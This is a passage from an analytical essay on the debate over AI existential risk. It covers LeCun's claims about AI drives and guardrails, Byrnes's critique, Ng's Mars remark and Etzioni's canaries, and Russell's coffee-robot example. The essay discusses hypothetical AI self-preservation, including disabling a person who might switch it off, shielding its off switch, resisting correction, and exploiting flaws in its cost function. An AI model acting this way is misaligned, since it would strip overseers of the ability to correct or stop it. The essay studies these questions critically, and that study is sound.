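That is a large concession to Russell, because it allows that superintelligent machines may exist and that people may arm them. Avoiding the disaster he described would then depend on the machines obeying people. The evolutionary argument does not show that they would, because a machine with no urge to rebel may still have Russell's reason to resist being stopped.

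### LeCun's earlier versions

LeCun had been making the argument for years, and some versions gave machines more of an inner life than the essay did. In Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, he said AIs would most likely have emotions, and called it a misconception that they won't. He made an exception for specialised AIs such as a car's autopilot. He described emotions as the effect of basic drives and the anticipation of reward. But he saw "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc.", and said engineers could build in altruism instead. On this view, machines do have drives, and safety depends on which ones engineers give them.

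In February 2016 LeCun posted a half-joking version of his argument on Facebook, quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016). He wrote that building robots that take over the world would require a series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He added that if somebody did design a malevolent machine, others could build a specialised AI just to destroy it, and the specialised AI would win because the malevolent machine would have to spend some of its computing power on taking over the world.

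Muehlhauser ignored the duel and answered the rest much as he had answered Pinker in 2014, adding that he knew of no one worried about malevolent AI. He also quoted Russell's mathematical description of the problem of an incomplete objective. If a system is optimising a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, and one of them may be something that people care about.

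In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, an interviewer asked LeCun about a hedge fund bot that is programmed to maximise returns and finds that the best method is to buy up food and then destroy the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that most companies are neither good nor evil and simply maximise profits, and that rules and laws stop them from wrecking the economy. He said the same would be true of AI, and that learning to make it reliable would take time, as learning to build aeroplanes that don't crash had. This differs from the evolutionary defence because LeCun in effect concedes that an objective can lead to terrible behaviour and relies on outside restraint, which works as long as the authorities notice in time and are stronger than whatever they are restraining.

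LeCun went further on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019. Asked whether HAL was evil for killing the astronauts, he called it an example of "value misalignment". He said that a machine given an objective without constraints such as "don't kill people" will, if it has the power, do stupid or damaging things to achieve it. This is close to Russell's own argument, but LeCun's essay with Zador that year presents HAL as a machine acting to preserve itself and does not discuss misaligned objectives.

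In that interview, LeCun disagreed with Russell about how hard the problem is. He argued that societies already shape people's objective functions by penalising bad behaviour, and that they have written laws for thousands of years. He said engineers could hardwire some limits into machines, like the oath that doctors take. He thought Asimov's laws of robotics were impractical, though the essay presents the first law as a recognition that people choose what a machine's intelligence is for. He also thought it was too early to ask how to design such objectives, because nobody yet had an autonomous intelligent machine.

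The comparison with law is useful, but laws can leave a great deal unsaid because the people who follow them usually have other motives for behaving well. A driver who obeys the speed limit, for example, usually also wants to avoid hitting a child. A machine that pursues only its written objective has no other motives to make up for what the objective omits.

### Pinker's version, and Russell's answer to it

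Steven Pinker had reached the same conclusion from psychology. In 2014 he accused people who feared AI of projecting the mentality of a dominant male onto intelligence. In June 2020, on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*, he said that what someone wants and how to get it are "two logically independent questions", and guessed that Russell would agree. He cited Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, which he took to mean that reasoning cannot choose its own goals. Russell had already traced the idea back to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal.

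Russell accepted the premise of LeCun and Zador's essay, that intelligence brings no drive to dominate. This premise is close to the orthogonality thesis, and it supports both sides, because a clever machine need not want power or care about sparing people. To conclude that such a machine will be safe, one must also assume that its makers will give it good goals, while the case for danger assumes that they may leave something out and that the machine will be capable enough for the omission to matter. Both assumptions are claims about engineering, which neither neuroscience nor psychology can settle.

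Pinker also argued that reasoning beings tend towards decency. A person who wants to persuade others cannot insist that only his own interests count, because nothing in logic distinguishes "me" from "you", so conversation pushes him towards something like the golden rule. Pinker made this conditional on our interests "depend[ing] on how others treat us". A machine that needs human cooperation might meet that condition, but one powerful enough to get its way without persuading anyone would not. A speaker can also recite the golden rule convincingly without following it.

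Russell raised the puzzle of why people don't keep the preferences they were born with, when a rational agent has a reason to resist such a change. Muehlhauser had argued against Kelly that agents have this reason, which doesn't depend on any instinct.

According to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell replied to LeCun in the 2019 Facebook thread by describing a robot that disables a person who might switch it off, though it has "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully". LeCun and Zador had shown that a machine is unlikely to want power for its own sake, but their essay does not discuss whether it might want power or survival as a means to something else.

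### A machine with built-in drives

LeCun gave his fullest answer in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which sketches a design loosely based on the brain. A perception module estimates the present state of the world. A world model predicts what would follow from each possible action. A cost module scores the predicted states for "discomfort", and an actor module searches for the actions with the lowest total score.

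Engineers define the machine's basic nature in advance by writing the intrinsic cost, one part of the cost module. Neither learning nor outside interference may alter this part, because LeCun wanted to prevent the machine from drifting into bad behaviour. A second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost include pleasure in human company and in praise, discomfort at human pain, and curiosity. For robots, he also suggests equivalents of pain, hunger and "instinctive fears", triggered by dangerous heat, excessive force or a low battery. These robot features are sensible for an expensive machine, but they also amount to a survival instinct, which LeCun had earlier seen no reason for machines to have.

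Steven Byrnes discussed this part of LeCun's paper in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Byrnes works full time on how to write such a cost function and shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work. LeCun had claimed that the design would lead to controllable and even kind machines. Byrnes thought it might, but only after somebody solved a hard problem that LeCun's paper covers in a few phrases.

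Byrnes started with the selfish drives. A machine that dislikes a low battery, and realises that people might decide not to recharge it, has a reason to charm them or, better still, to secure a power supply they don't control. A machine that avoids pain has a similar reason to limit what people can do to it, and a curious one may want freedom from people who give it nothing interesting to do. Engineers could leave out these three drives, but Byrnes thought the machine might not learn properly without curiosity. Even a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, would create the same incentives. He also rejected the idea that people need only treat their machines well, because sociopaths feel hunger and pain too but do not reliably return kindness.

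The kindly drives are supposed to outweigh all this, and here Byrnes had to guess what LeCun meant. In his reconstruction, people watch video recorded by the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Is the robot interacting with humans?
- Are humans nearby experiencing joy?
- Is it in their company?
- Is a human praising it?
- Is a human in pain?

Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost. If the robot then strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin drips, so that they thanked it constantly, it could score ten on each of the first four questions and zero for pain. Byrnes meant this as an example of a situation that gets an excellent score but that nobody would want, not as a prediction.

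He worries more generally that the actor, in searching for the plan with the lowest cost, will tend to find the places where the frozen network is wrong. For example, the robot might find that films of happy people lower its cost, and that films with certain strange textures lower it even more because the network misjudges them. The critic has a similar weakness, since it must evaluate plans quite unlike anything in its experience. Making the intrinsic cost unalterable prevents the robot's values from drifting, but it also makes any mistakes in that cost permanent.

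Byrnes is right that the paper gives no good reason to expect a controllable machine. His stronger claim, that the machine would probably seek power, is less well supported because it depends on his own reconstruction, and a careful team would surely do better than five ratings per frame. The cost module in LeCun's design receives the machine's internal representation of the world rather than raw video, so engineers might be able to attach the cost to the machine's concept of a contented person. But the machine revises its concepts as it learns, and a module that can't change may eventually respond to them incorrectly.

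Byrnes anticipated the defense that everything in LeCun's paper is sketchy because he was only describing a vision. He wrote that if biologists proposed to create a new intelligent species, they would stop until they knew whether it would care about people, and nobody would treat that question as one more detail to fill in later.

### Guardrails, submission and empathy

LeCun's later statements do not engage with Byrnes's objection in any detail. One of his responses is that the whole subject is premature. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, quotes him comparing worry about superhuman alignment today to worry about turbojets, presumably before anyone had one. This does not answer Byrnes, who was asking how the design LeCun had proposed would be controllable, as LeCun had said it would be. It would be a reasonable answer if LeCun had made no claims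 about safety.

In the 2024 Harvard lecture, LeCun gave a clearer account of the mechanism. He now divided the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the machine is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which nobody can alter and which apply to every step of a plan. Roughly, the machine chooses the actions that minimise

C(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T),

where s₁ to s_T are the states that its world model predicts, C is the task cost of the final state, and G is the guardrail cost of each state. In the terms of the wider dispute, G is a safeguard term.

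Suppose a hospital robot has to bring someone a cup of coffee, and its only guardrail penalises collisions with people.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, knocking over a nurse | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Around the nurse, across a patient's oxygen tube | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The long way round | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The guardrail protects the nurse, but the robot then chooses the second plan because no guardrail covers oxygen tubes. Engineers can add one, and after enough testing the robot may be very safe on that ward. LeCun expected to solve the alignment problem this way, "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". The method suits mistakes that show up in a test and do limited damage. It is less convincing for a machine that can tell a test from the real world, or for mistakes that appear only when the machine has more power than it had in the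 sandbox.

LeCun claims in his slides that guardrails can make such machines "safe by construction". He also lists unsolved problems, two of which bear directly on that claim. One is planning with an inaccurate world model, since a guardrail cannot penalise harm that the machine fails to foresee. The other is learning the cost module through inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an objective from observed behaviour. Russell proposes something similar, but he also wants the machine to remain uncertain about the objective.

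In his slides, LeCun also repeated the idea from the 2016 joke, writing that if bad people got hold of powerful AI, "the Good Guys' AI police" would take it down.

LeCun did not mean this argument to cover the language models that companies were selling. He told his Harvard audience that these models "are not controllable" and could not be fixed without a major redesign. If each word-fragment has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* fragments is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of a thousand fragments would be right only about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, so it has little bearing on a system that checks and revises its work. Still, his position means that the guardrails offer no protection from language models.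 According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he was reassured about those models because he did not think them powerful enough to be a threat.

In 2025 LeCun's fellow prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people would stay safe only if AI had something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of LeCun's own idea. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* reports that LeCun named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails, along with many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He described the guardrails as "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans".

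This is consistent with the 2019 essay, since engineers can supply good instincts if evolution gave machines none. But the essay's reassurance rested on machines having no instincts, and by 2025 LeCun was saying that they would need the right ones. A working submission guardrail would answer much of Byrnes's objection, because it would oppose the behaviour he feared. Somebody would still have to define submission in a form that a machine can calculate. If the definition were obeying orders, for instance, a capable machine might satisfy it more easily by influencing which orders people give.

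### "We will still be their boss"

LeCun has not changed his mind about dominance. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that fears of AI wiping out humanity were "preposterous" and that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", even among humans, as Business Insider reported. In the 2024 slides, he calls the idea of a robot takeover a mistaken projection of human nature onto machines.

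By 2026 LeCun had left Meta and was executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation published in the journal *Dædalus*, is mainly about AI in science. In it, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but that this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs. He says most of the industry is wrong to think it need only scale up what it has.

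LeCun expects scientists to work with AI for a long time as a supervisor works with a doctoral student, except that a supervisor wants the student to become independent eventually. Even if the machines are better than people at research, he says, "we will still be their boss", because people use these tools to help themselves. That is a good reason for people to want to stay in charge, but in this conversation he does not explain what would keep them in charge.

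## Ng and Etzioni's case: the danger is remote and the alarm costly

Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni relied much less than LeCun on claims about a machine's goals. Ng argued that machines capable of causing a catastrophe were so far off that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet. Both also thought the alarm did damage. Ng said it drew attention away from job losses, and Etzioni said it made people forget the benefits of AI. All of this could be true even if Russell was right about fixed objectives.

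### How the Mars remark changed

The subject already irritated Ng in early 2015. In *AI Won’t End the World, But It Might Take Your Job*, published on 2 February, McMillan (2015) quoted him calling talk of an apocalyptic superintelligence "a distraction". The comparison with Mars appeared later that month in an interview with the news website Fusion. The interview, now on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, was online by 27 February, when Siegel (2015) shared it on the robotics website Robohub.

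Ng told Fusion that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that hundreds of years from now, colonists there might be dying of pollution, and someone might ask how he could not care about them. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

In March 2015 Ng gave a keynote at a conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia. The abstract, which appears in insideHPC's *Livestream GTC Keynote on Deep Learning at Baidu at 11:00am PT* (2015), described a talk that would separate hype from reality and mentioned "evil killer robots". The version of Ng's remark that allows for killer robots in the far future probably comes from this talk. According to *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, he began by saying that there is "a big difference between intelligence and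 sentience".

A year later Ng put the remark much more briefly. At the Structure Data conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, he said that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He did not object to other people forming committees on the subject, but he did not want to sit on one. In a Quora answer that HuffPost republished, he replaced "killer robots" with "evil superintelligence" and added that nobody had even landed on Mars yet. At Stanford in 2017 he softened the comparison to "a little bit like" (Stanford GSB, 2017). Later that year *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quoted a version ending "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

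In the Fusion interview Ng was explaining his own choice of research, but at Structure Data he was judging anyone who worried. "Plenty of time" is a forecast, and it is more confident than his admission to Fusion that he didn't know how to work on the problem. Blumenthal and colleagues also cited the remark against a call to ban autonomous weapons, which armies could build without superintelligence. By then people were using it to dismiss a danger that Ng had not been discussing.

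### Nothing useful to do yet

Ng's case is strongest as a claim about what researchers could usefully do. He told Fusion that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He pointed to machine translation, where the best systems had processed nearly all the world's text that existed in both English and Chinese but still translated much worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. People must therefore learn in some other way, and nobody knew how to copy it.

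Ng also wrote in his Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which people label each example with the right answer. The supply of labelled data therefore limited what deep learning could do. He hoped for a breakthrough in other methods but said nobody could predict when one would come.

If Ng was right, a safety researcher in 2015 would have been trying to control a machine whose workings nobody could describe. An engineer in 1880 who wanted to prevent computer fraud could have studied telegraph clerks, but little of what he learned would have helped once computers existed. Ng saw a more immediate problem in unemployment. He predicted at Structure Data that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income, but he doubted that the United States was ready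 for one, so he also proposed paying people to study. In The Ringer's *Talking AI Disruption With the Man Who Built Google's Brain* (2017), he said that jobs were the real issue, though he did not want to stop AI from getting better.

Ng weakened his case by talking about evil and sentience, because Russell's machine could do harm without either. A delivery system could speed past a school to raise its score without feeling anything about the children. But Ng's point about missing algorithms still holds, because a machine would have to be far more capable than anything in 2015 to cause the catastrophe Russell described.

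Ng gave much less support for his dates. The Fusion interviewer asked about sentient AI in 40 years' time and noticed that Ng did not answer. Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, and then said he didn't know. By May 2015 he was saying that he did not know what would happen even in the next five years, which left him little basis for confidence about the next hundred. The translation example shows that the methods of 2015 fell short, but not how long it would take to find better ones.

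His forecast about jobs also looks doubtful. At the end of 2019 American unemployment was at its lowest in about fifty years, so if AI was destroying jobs, other employers were creating more than enough to replace them.

### An asteroid and a voyage without air

Russell answered Ng in IEEE Spectrum. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take. The right time to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as when the danger will arrive.

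That is true, but it doesn't quite answer Ng. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path, and engineers know enough physics to try to deflect it. Ng denied that AI researchers were in a similar position.

Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous machines will arrive in 50 years, researchers will understand roughly how those machines work in 40, and making them safe takes 15 years of work on a known design. If work done before the design is known is worthless, starting today doesn't help, as Ng said. But researchers would then have only ten years for the safety work and would finish five years too late, so somebody would have to delay the machines, which Ng would probably not have welcomed.

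If a year of early work is worth even a fifth of a later year, 25 years of early work would make up the missing five years. Researchers would then have to start no later than 15 years from now. They could safely wait that long if they knew these dates, but nobody does, which is a reason to start sooner.

The dispute is therefore about how much early work is worth. Ng's only argument that it was worth nothing was that he did not know how to do it himself. Within two years of Ng's interview, Russell and his colleagues had published the off-switch game, whose result does not depend on how a machine works inside. Its critics point out that it does not explain how to build a machine whose goal is what is best for people. This suggests early work is worth something, though perhaps not very much.

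Russell's other reply is better. Ng's comparison sounds persuasive partly because moving billions of people to Mars is so unlikely, but companies and governments were already spending heavily on making AI more capable. Russell thought a closer comparison would be sending everyone to Mars without first working out how they would get air, water and food there.

Overpopulation would be a late result of a successful colony, and the colonists would have generations to deal with it, whereas without air they would die on arrival. Which comparison fits AI better depends on whether people could keep fixing mistakes as they appeared or the first very capable machines could prevent people from correcting them. Neither comparison settles that question. But Russell's shows that some preparation can begin before there is a design, since a planner can work out how much oxygen a person needs without knowing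 what the ship will look like.

### Old fears and lost benefits

In remarks that Russell quotes, Etzioni made a different complaint, comparing the fear of killer robots to that of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. When people don't know what a technology will do to them, he said, "our fearful minds fill in the details". He also said that gloomy predictions often ignore the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. Mark Zuckerberg put this more bluntly during his 2017 quarrel with Musk, saying, "If you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars".

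People have raised many false alarms about new technology, so scepticism about another is reasonable. But the weavers are an awkward example, because they feared for their livelihoods and the wages of handloom weavers did collapse in the early nineteenth century. Job loss was also the danger that Ng considered real, so anyone who accepts Etzioni's comparison in full has to dismiss Ng's worry along with Russell's.

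Russell replied that ignorance could hardly explain the concerns of Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener or Marvin Minsky, who were among the founders of computing and AI. The Fusion article mentions a more recent example, Demis Hassabis, who made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. Russell compared calling such people Luddites to accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism for saying that fission reactions need to be controlled.

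Russell thought the argument from benefits was "precisely backwards". If AI had no benefits, nobody would build it and there would be no danger. And if its builders fail to control the risks, there will be no benefits. He cited nuclear power, whose growth slowed so much after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl that between 1991 and 2010 the world added about a tenth as much net capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl.

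Russell's reply answers the charge that he was "against AI", because in 2019 he was asking researchers to build it differently. But Etzioni could have used the nuclear example too. Public fear, as well as the accidents themselves, held back nuclear power, and countries that closed reactors often burned more coal or gas than they otherwise would have, which kills people through air pollution. Zuckerberg's point is also a serious objection to any proposal for delay, because if driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, more people die each year without them. It therefore applies more to the barrier that Russell wants now than to the research he wanted in 2019. Whether a delay is worth the harm it causes depends on the size of the risk, which neither Etzioni nor Zuckerberg estimated in these remarks.

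### Etzioni's call to arms

Etzioni had himself called for safety research twenty-five years before *Human Compatible*. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) urged researchers to find a credible way to keep autonomous agents from doing harm before releasing them. They imagined a robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent that frees up disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

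Their solution was a rule called *dont-disturb*, which names something the agent must never do, even under orders. Suppose the rule forbids deleting files that have no backup on tape, and someone tells the agent to free up space. Before the agent adds "delete this paper" to its plan, it compares the effects of the deletion with the rule and finds a conflict. It can then copy the paper to tape before deleting it, or look for another way to free up space. A weaker rule, *restore*, requires the agent to tidy up after itself unless that would conflict with its orders.

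The *dont-disturb* rule is a safeguard term. Like LeCun's guardrails, it protects only what somebody has thought to list. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. They called weakening these assumptions one of the most important remaining problems.

The paper never mentions superintelligence, so Etzioni did not contradict himself when he later dismissed fears of it. But the paper is useful evidence on whether early work can be productive. Weld and Etzioni described an agent that carries out an order and destroys something the order didn't mention, which is Russell's problem on a small scale, at a time when hardly any such agents existed. Their description still holds, but their method is less useful now because it needs a planner with an explicit list of everything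 each action will change, and a language model has no such list.

### What the alarm might cost

Speakers directly discussed the harm that alarm could do at a debate in Washington on 30 June 2015, held by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. They were Russell; Nate Soares, who ran MIRI; the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin; and Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president (Krakovna 2015, *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*). Their estimates of when superhuman AI might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years.

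Atkinson warned that dwelling on "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or cause a backlash that halted progress, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*. But he agreed with Russell, against Ng, that safety work should start now. Veloso wanted more funding for research on building protections into future systems.

Investment in AI grew enormously over the following decade rather than drying up, and some critics came to make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction attracts money by making the technology sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines this claim as one step in the argument that such talk distracts from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that the success of ChatGPT both attracted the investment and made people worry. But it accepts that technology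 executives may distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves instead.

Ng had complained from the start that the alarm was a distraction. In his Quora answer he said fear of killer AI was already causing policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom", and at Stanford he said people were using the hype to whitewash job displacement. He named no programme that had lost money or attention as a result. The complaint became much more common after the release of ChatGPT. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the line.

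The best test so far is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third answered all three questions.

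The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result came close to supporting Ng. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their figures (P = 0.051). When they asked the question again in the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

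This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Ng's complaint about policy makers therefore remains largely untested.

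Talk of extinction may not move the public much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on it have not led to sustained action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want the public to act on extinction risk have a problem, and fear of extinction is less likely to be crowding out other worries.

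### Canaries and a one-in-ten-million estimate

In 2020 Etzioni said what would change his mind. He wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review* on how to tell whether AI was about to destroy civilisation, and proposed watching for "canaries", new capabilities that would give "an early warning of AI breakthroughs on the horizon". *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them:

- programs that formulate their own learning problems
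- fully self-driving cars
- AI doctors
- limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to

He thought success on the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, would come too late to serve as a warning.

Etzioni's canaries improved on Ng's Mars remark because they gave people specific signs to look for. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objected that he was still guessing which technologies would come first, without historical data. A canary is also useful only if it collapses early enough to leave time to prepare. Etzioni expected ample time to design off switches, but in the example above, a canary that collapsed ten years before the danger would have been five years late. Language models now solve the pronoun puzzles easily, so at least one canary has already collapsed.

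Ng returned to the subject in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he wrote for a United States Senate forum on AI soon after the White House's executive order of October 2023. He said that he saw no "plausible path for AI to lead to human extinction". He added that fear was discouraging students from entering the field and might distract Congress from dangerous products, though he gave no figures for either. He also accused large companies of promoting fear to get rules that would keep out smaller competitors. That may be true of some of them, but people who sell AI also have a reason to play down the danger.

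By then Ng had largely stopped arguing from sentience. He imagined someone asking a system to cut carbon emissions and the system deciding to wipe out humanity, a scenario very close to Russell's problem of a fixed objective. He split the scenario into three steps, guessed the probability of each over the next hundred years, and multiplied the three together. The right-hand column shows the result with more pessimistic guesses, which are no better founded than Ng's.

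| Step | Ng's estimate | A more pessimistic guess |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Other leading systems fail to notice and stop it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 |

The result changes by a factor of 50,000. The second step is particularly doubtful because companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems meant to catch a flaw may well share it. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction. Ng called the numbers hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable, but still concluded that the risk was "vanishingly small". His method is sound, and critics can at least see which number to dispute.

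He suggested a canary of his own for biological weapons. He argued that drug companies would be using AI to produce many new cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist could use it to create a dangerous organism. Those cures might not give much warning, since a company has to prove that a cure is safe and effective before selling it, a delay that a terrorist would not face.

Ng also asked Congress to fund government agencies to work out how AI might cause harm, including catastrophic harm, and to estimate the chance of each scenario. In 2015 he had said he didn't know how anyone could productively work on such things.

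## The Facebook exchange of 2019, step by step

By the time of the Facebook thread, Russell and LeCun had been arguing for two years over LeCun's remark to the BBC that nobody would build human drives such as self-preservation into robots. In his *Vanity Fair* reply, Russell had said that a robot with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. He added that if you threatened a robot on its way to get coffee, "it's going to kill you".

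Russell was answering what LeCun had actually said, but he overstated his answer. A robot whose only goal is to switch itself off at noon has no reason to survive past noon, and a robot that can walk around a person has no need to attack them. In 2019 Russell replaced "any goal whatsoever" with a single, precisely defined case, which was much harder to refute but proved less.

### The coffee robot and LeCun's five replies

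The thread began when a reader, Elliot Olds, complained that LeCun had never addressed the main reason for worry. According to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Olds gave the example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. He wrote that it would resist being shut down and try to gain power because both would help it make money.

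Russell then described a toy Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent choosing actions in successive states, with known probabilities and rewards. The robot in the model gets its only reward from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell wrote that the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person will switch the robot off. He evidently intended the model to have no penalty for pressing the button, so pressing it only removes a risk that the robot will fail to fetch the coffee.

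Bengio asked LeCun what he made of this, and LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, its drive to preserve itself disappears, and people can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent and very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Competent builders would include a way to add new terms to the objective if the machine behaved badly, much as education and laws do for people.
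4. Even the most intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time with similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

LeCun's reply that the drive would end with the errand answers Russell's argument directly but concedes most of it. He had earlier told the BBC that the drive would not exist at all. The reply offers some reassurance if the robot has only one cup to fetch, but it does not help a person whom the robot disables on the way. It also does not apply to Olds's trading machine, which never finishes because it can always make more money.

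Russell had said what a machine with a certain objective would do. LeCun's reply about safeguards addressed a different question, whether any sensible person would build such a machine, and he said no one would. They could both be right, and if LeCun was, the danger is small, which matters more in practice than how a hypothetical machine would behave. But he did not say how builders would know that their safeguards covered everything important.

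Adding terms later handles that difficulty better, because nobody has to foresee everything. However, the robot would have a reason to resist being corrected as well as being switched off, as Muehlhauser had told Kelly in 2014. LeCun later pointed out that people can physically modify a machine's firmware, which is true as long as the machine cannot stop them.

The examples of the virus and the guardian machine concern what happens after the safeguards have failed. Both might limit the damage, but they don't show that the robot would leave the person alone. People have also survived many viruses because they were clever enough to invent vaccines and quarantine. The guardian machine would need its own objective, which its builders could also get wrong, and it would have to protect everything, while its opponent might need to find only one weak point.

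LeCun concluded that instrumental convergence would matter only in a "fantasy world" where engineers were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives". He disagreed with Russell mainly about what engineers would do, rather than how the machines would behave.

### Zador asks whether killing is the best plan

Zador agreed with most of this but disputed Russell's example, questioning whether switching off the human is the optimal solution. He argued that unless a robot is all-powerful, it takes a considerable risk by killing people, since they may retaliate or build well-armed "protector robots". An all-powerful robot, he said, would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the best plan.

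Russell sarcastically compared Zador's argument to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. In the MDP Russell had defined, pressing the button is the best plan. He also called Zador's solution terrifying and noted that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

Russell was right about his model. It had a robot with a button and one person to worry about, and Zador replaced this with a war against humanity, which is a different problem. But Zador's objection is reasonable when applied to Russell's language in *Vanity Fair*, because violence is usually a poor way to fetch coffee in a world with police, witnesses and other routes to the coffee machine. The toy model leaves these out, so it can't show how often violence would be the best plan in a world that has them.

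Zador then offered his own equation. If the problem is to find X and Y that add up to 4, he wrote, X = 642 and Y = −638 is a solution, but not a natural or likely one. He thought people focused on killing because it is one of the main solutions humans resort to.

Zador's equation counts against the idea that a machine would be drawn to murder, but a machine that maximises something chooses the plan with the highest score, however unnatural it looks. Killing may also be only one of a great many ways to keep an off switch from working. Another is his own force field, which would leave people alive but unable to correct the machine. His argument therefore lowers the estimated chance that a machine would kill people, but not the chance that they would lose control of it.

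LeCun returned to his 2016 comparison with a car that has no brakes, which only repeated his point about builders. He then replied more directly that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. If true, that would count against Russell, but orangutans live mostly alone and may have little to gain from ruling one another. Instrumental goals can also drive people strongly, since many work for forty years to earn money although most have no inborn desire for it.

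### "Why would we build machines that are not aligned to our values?"
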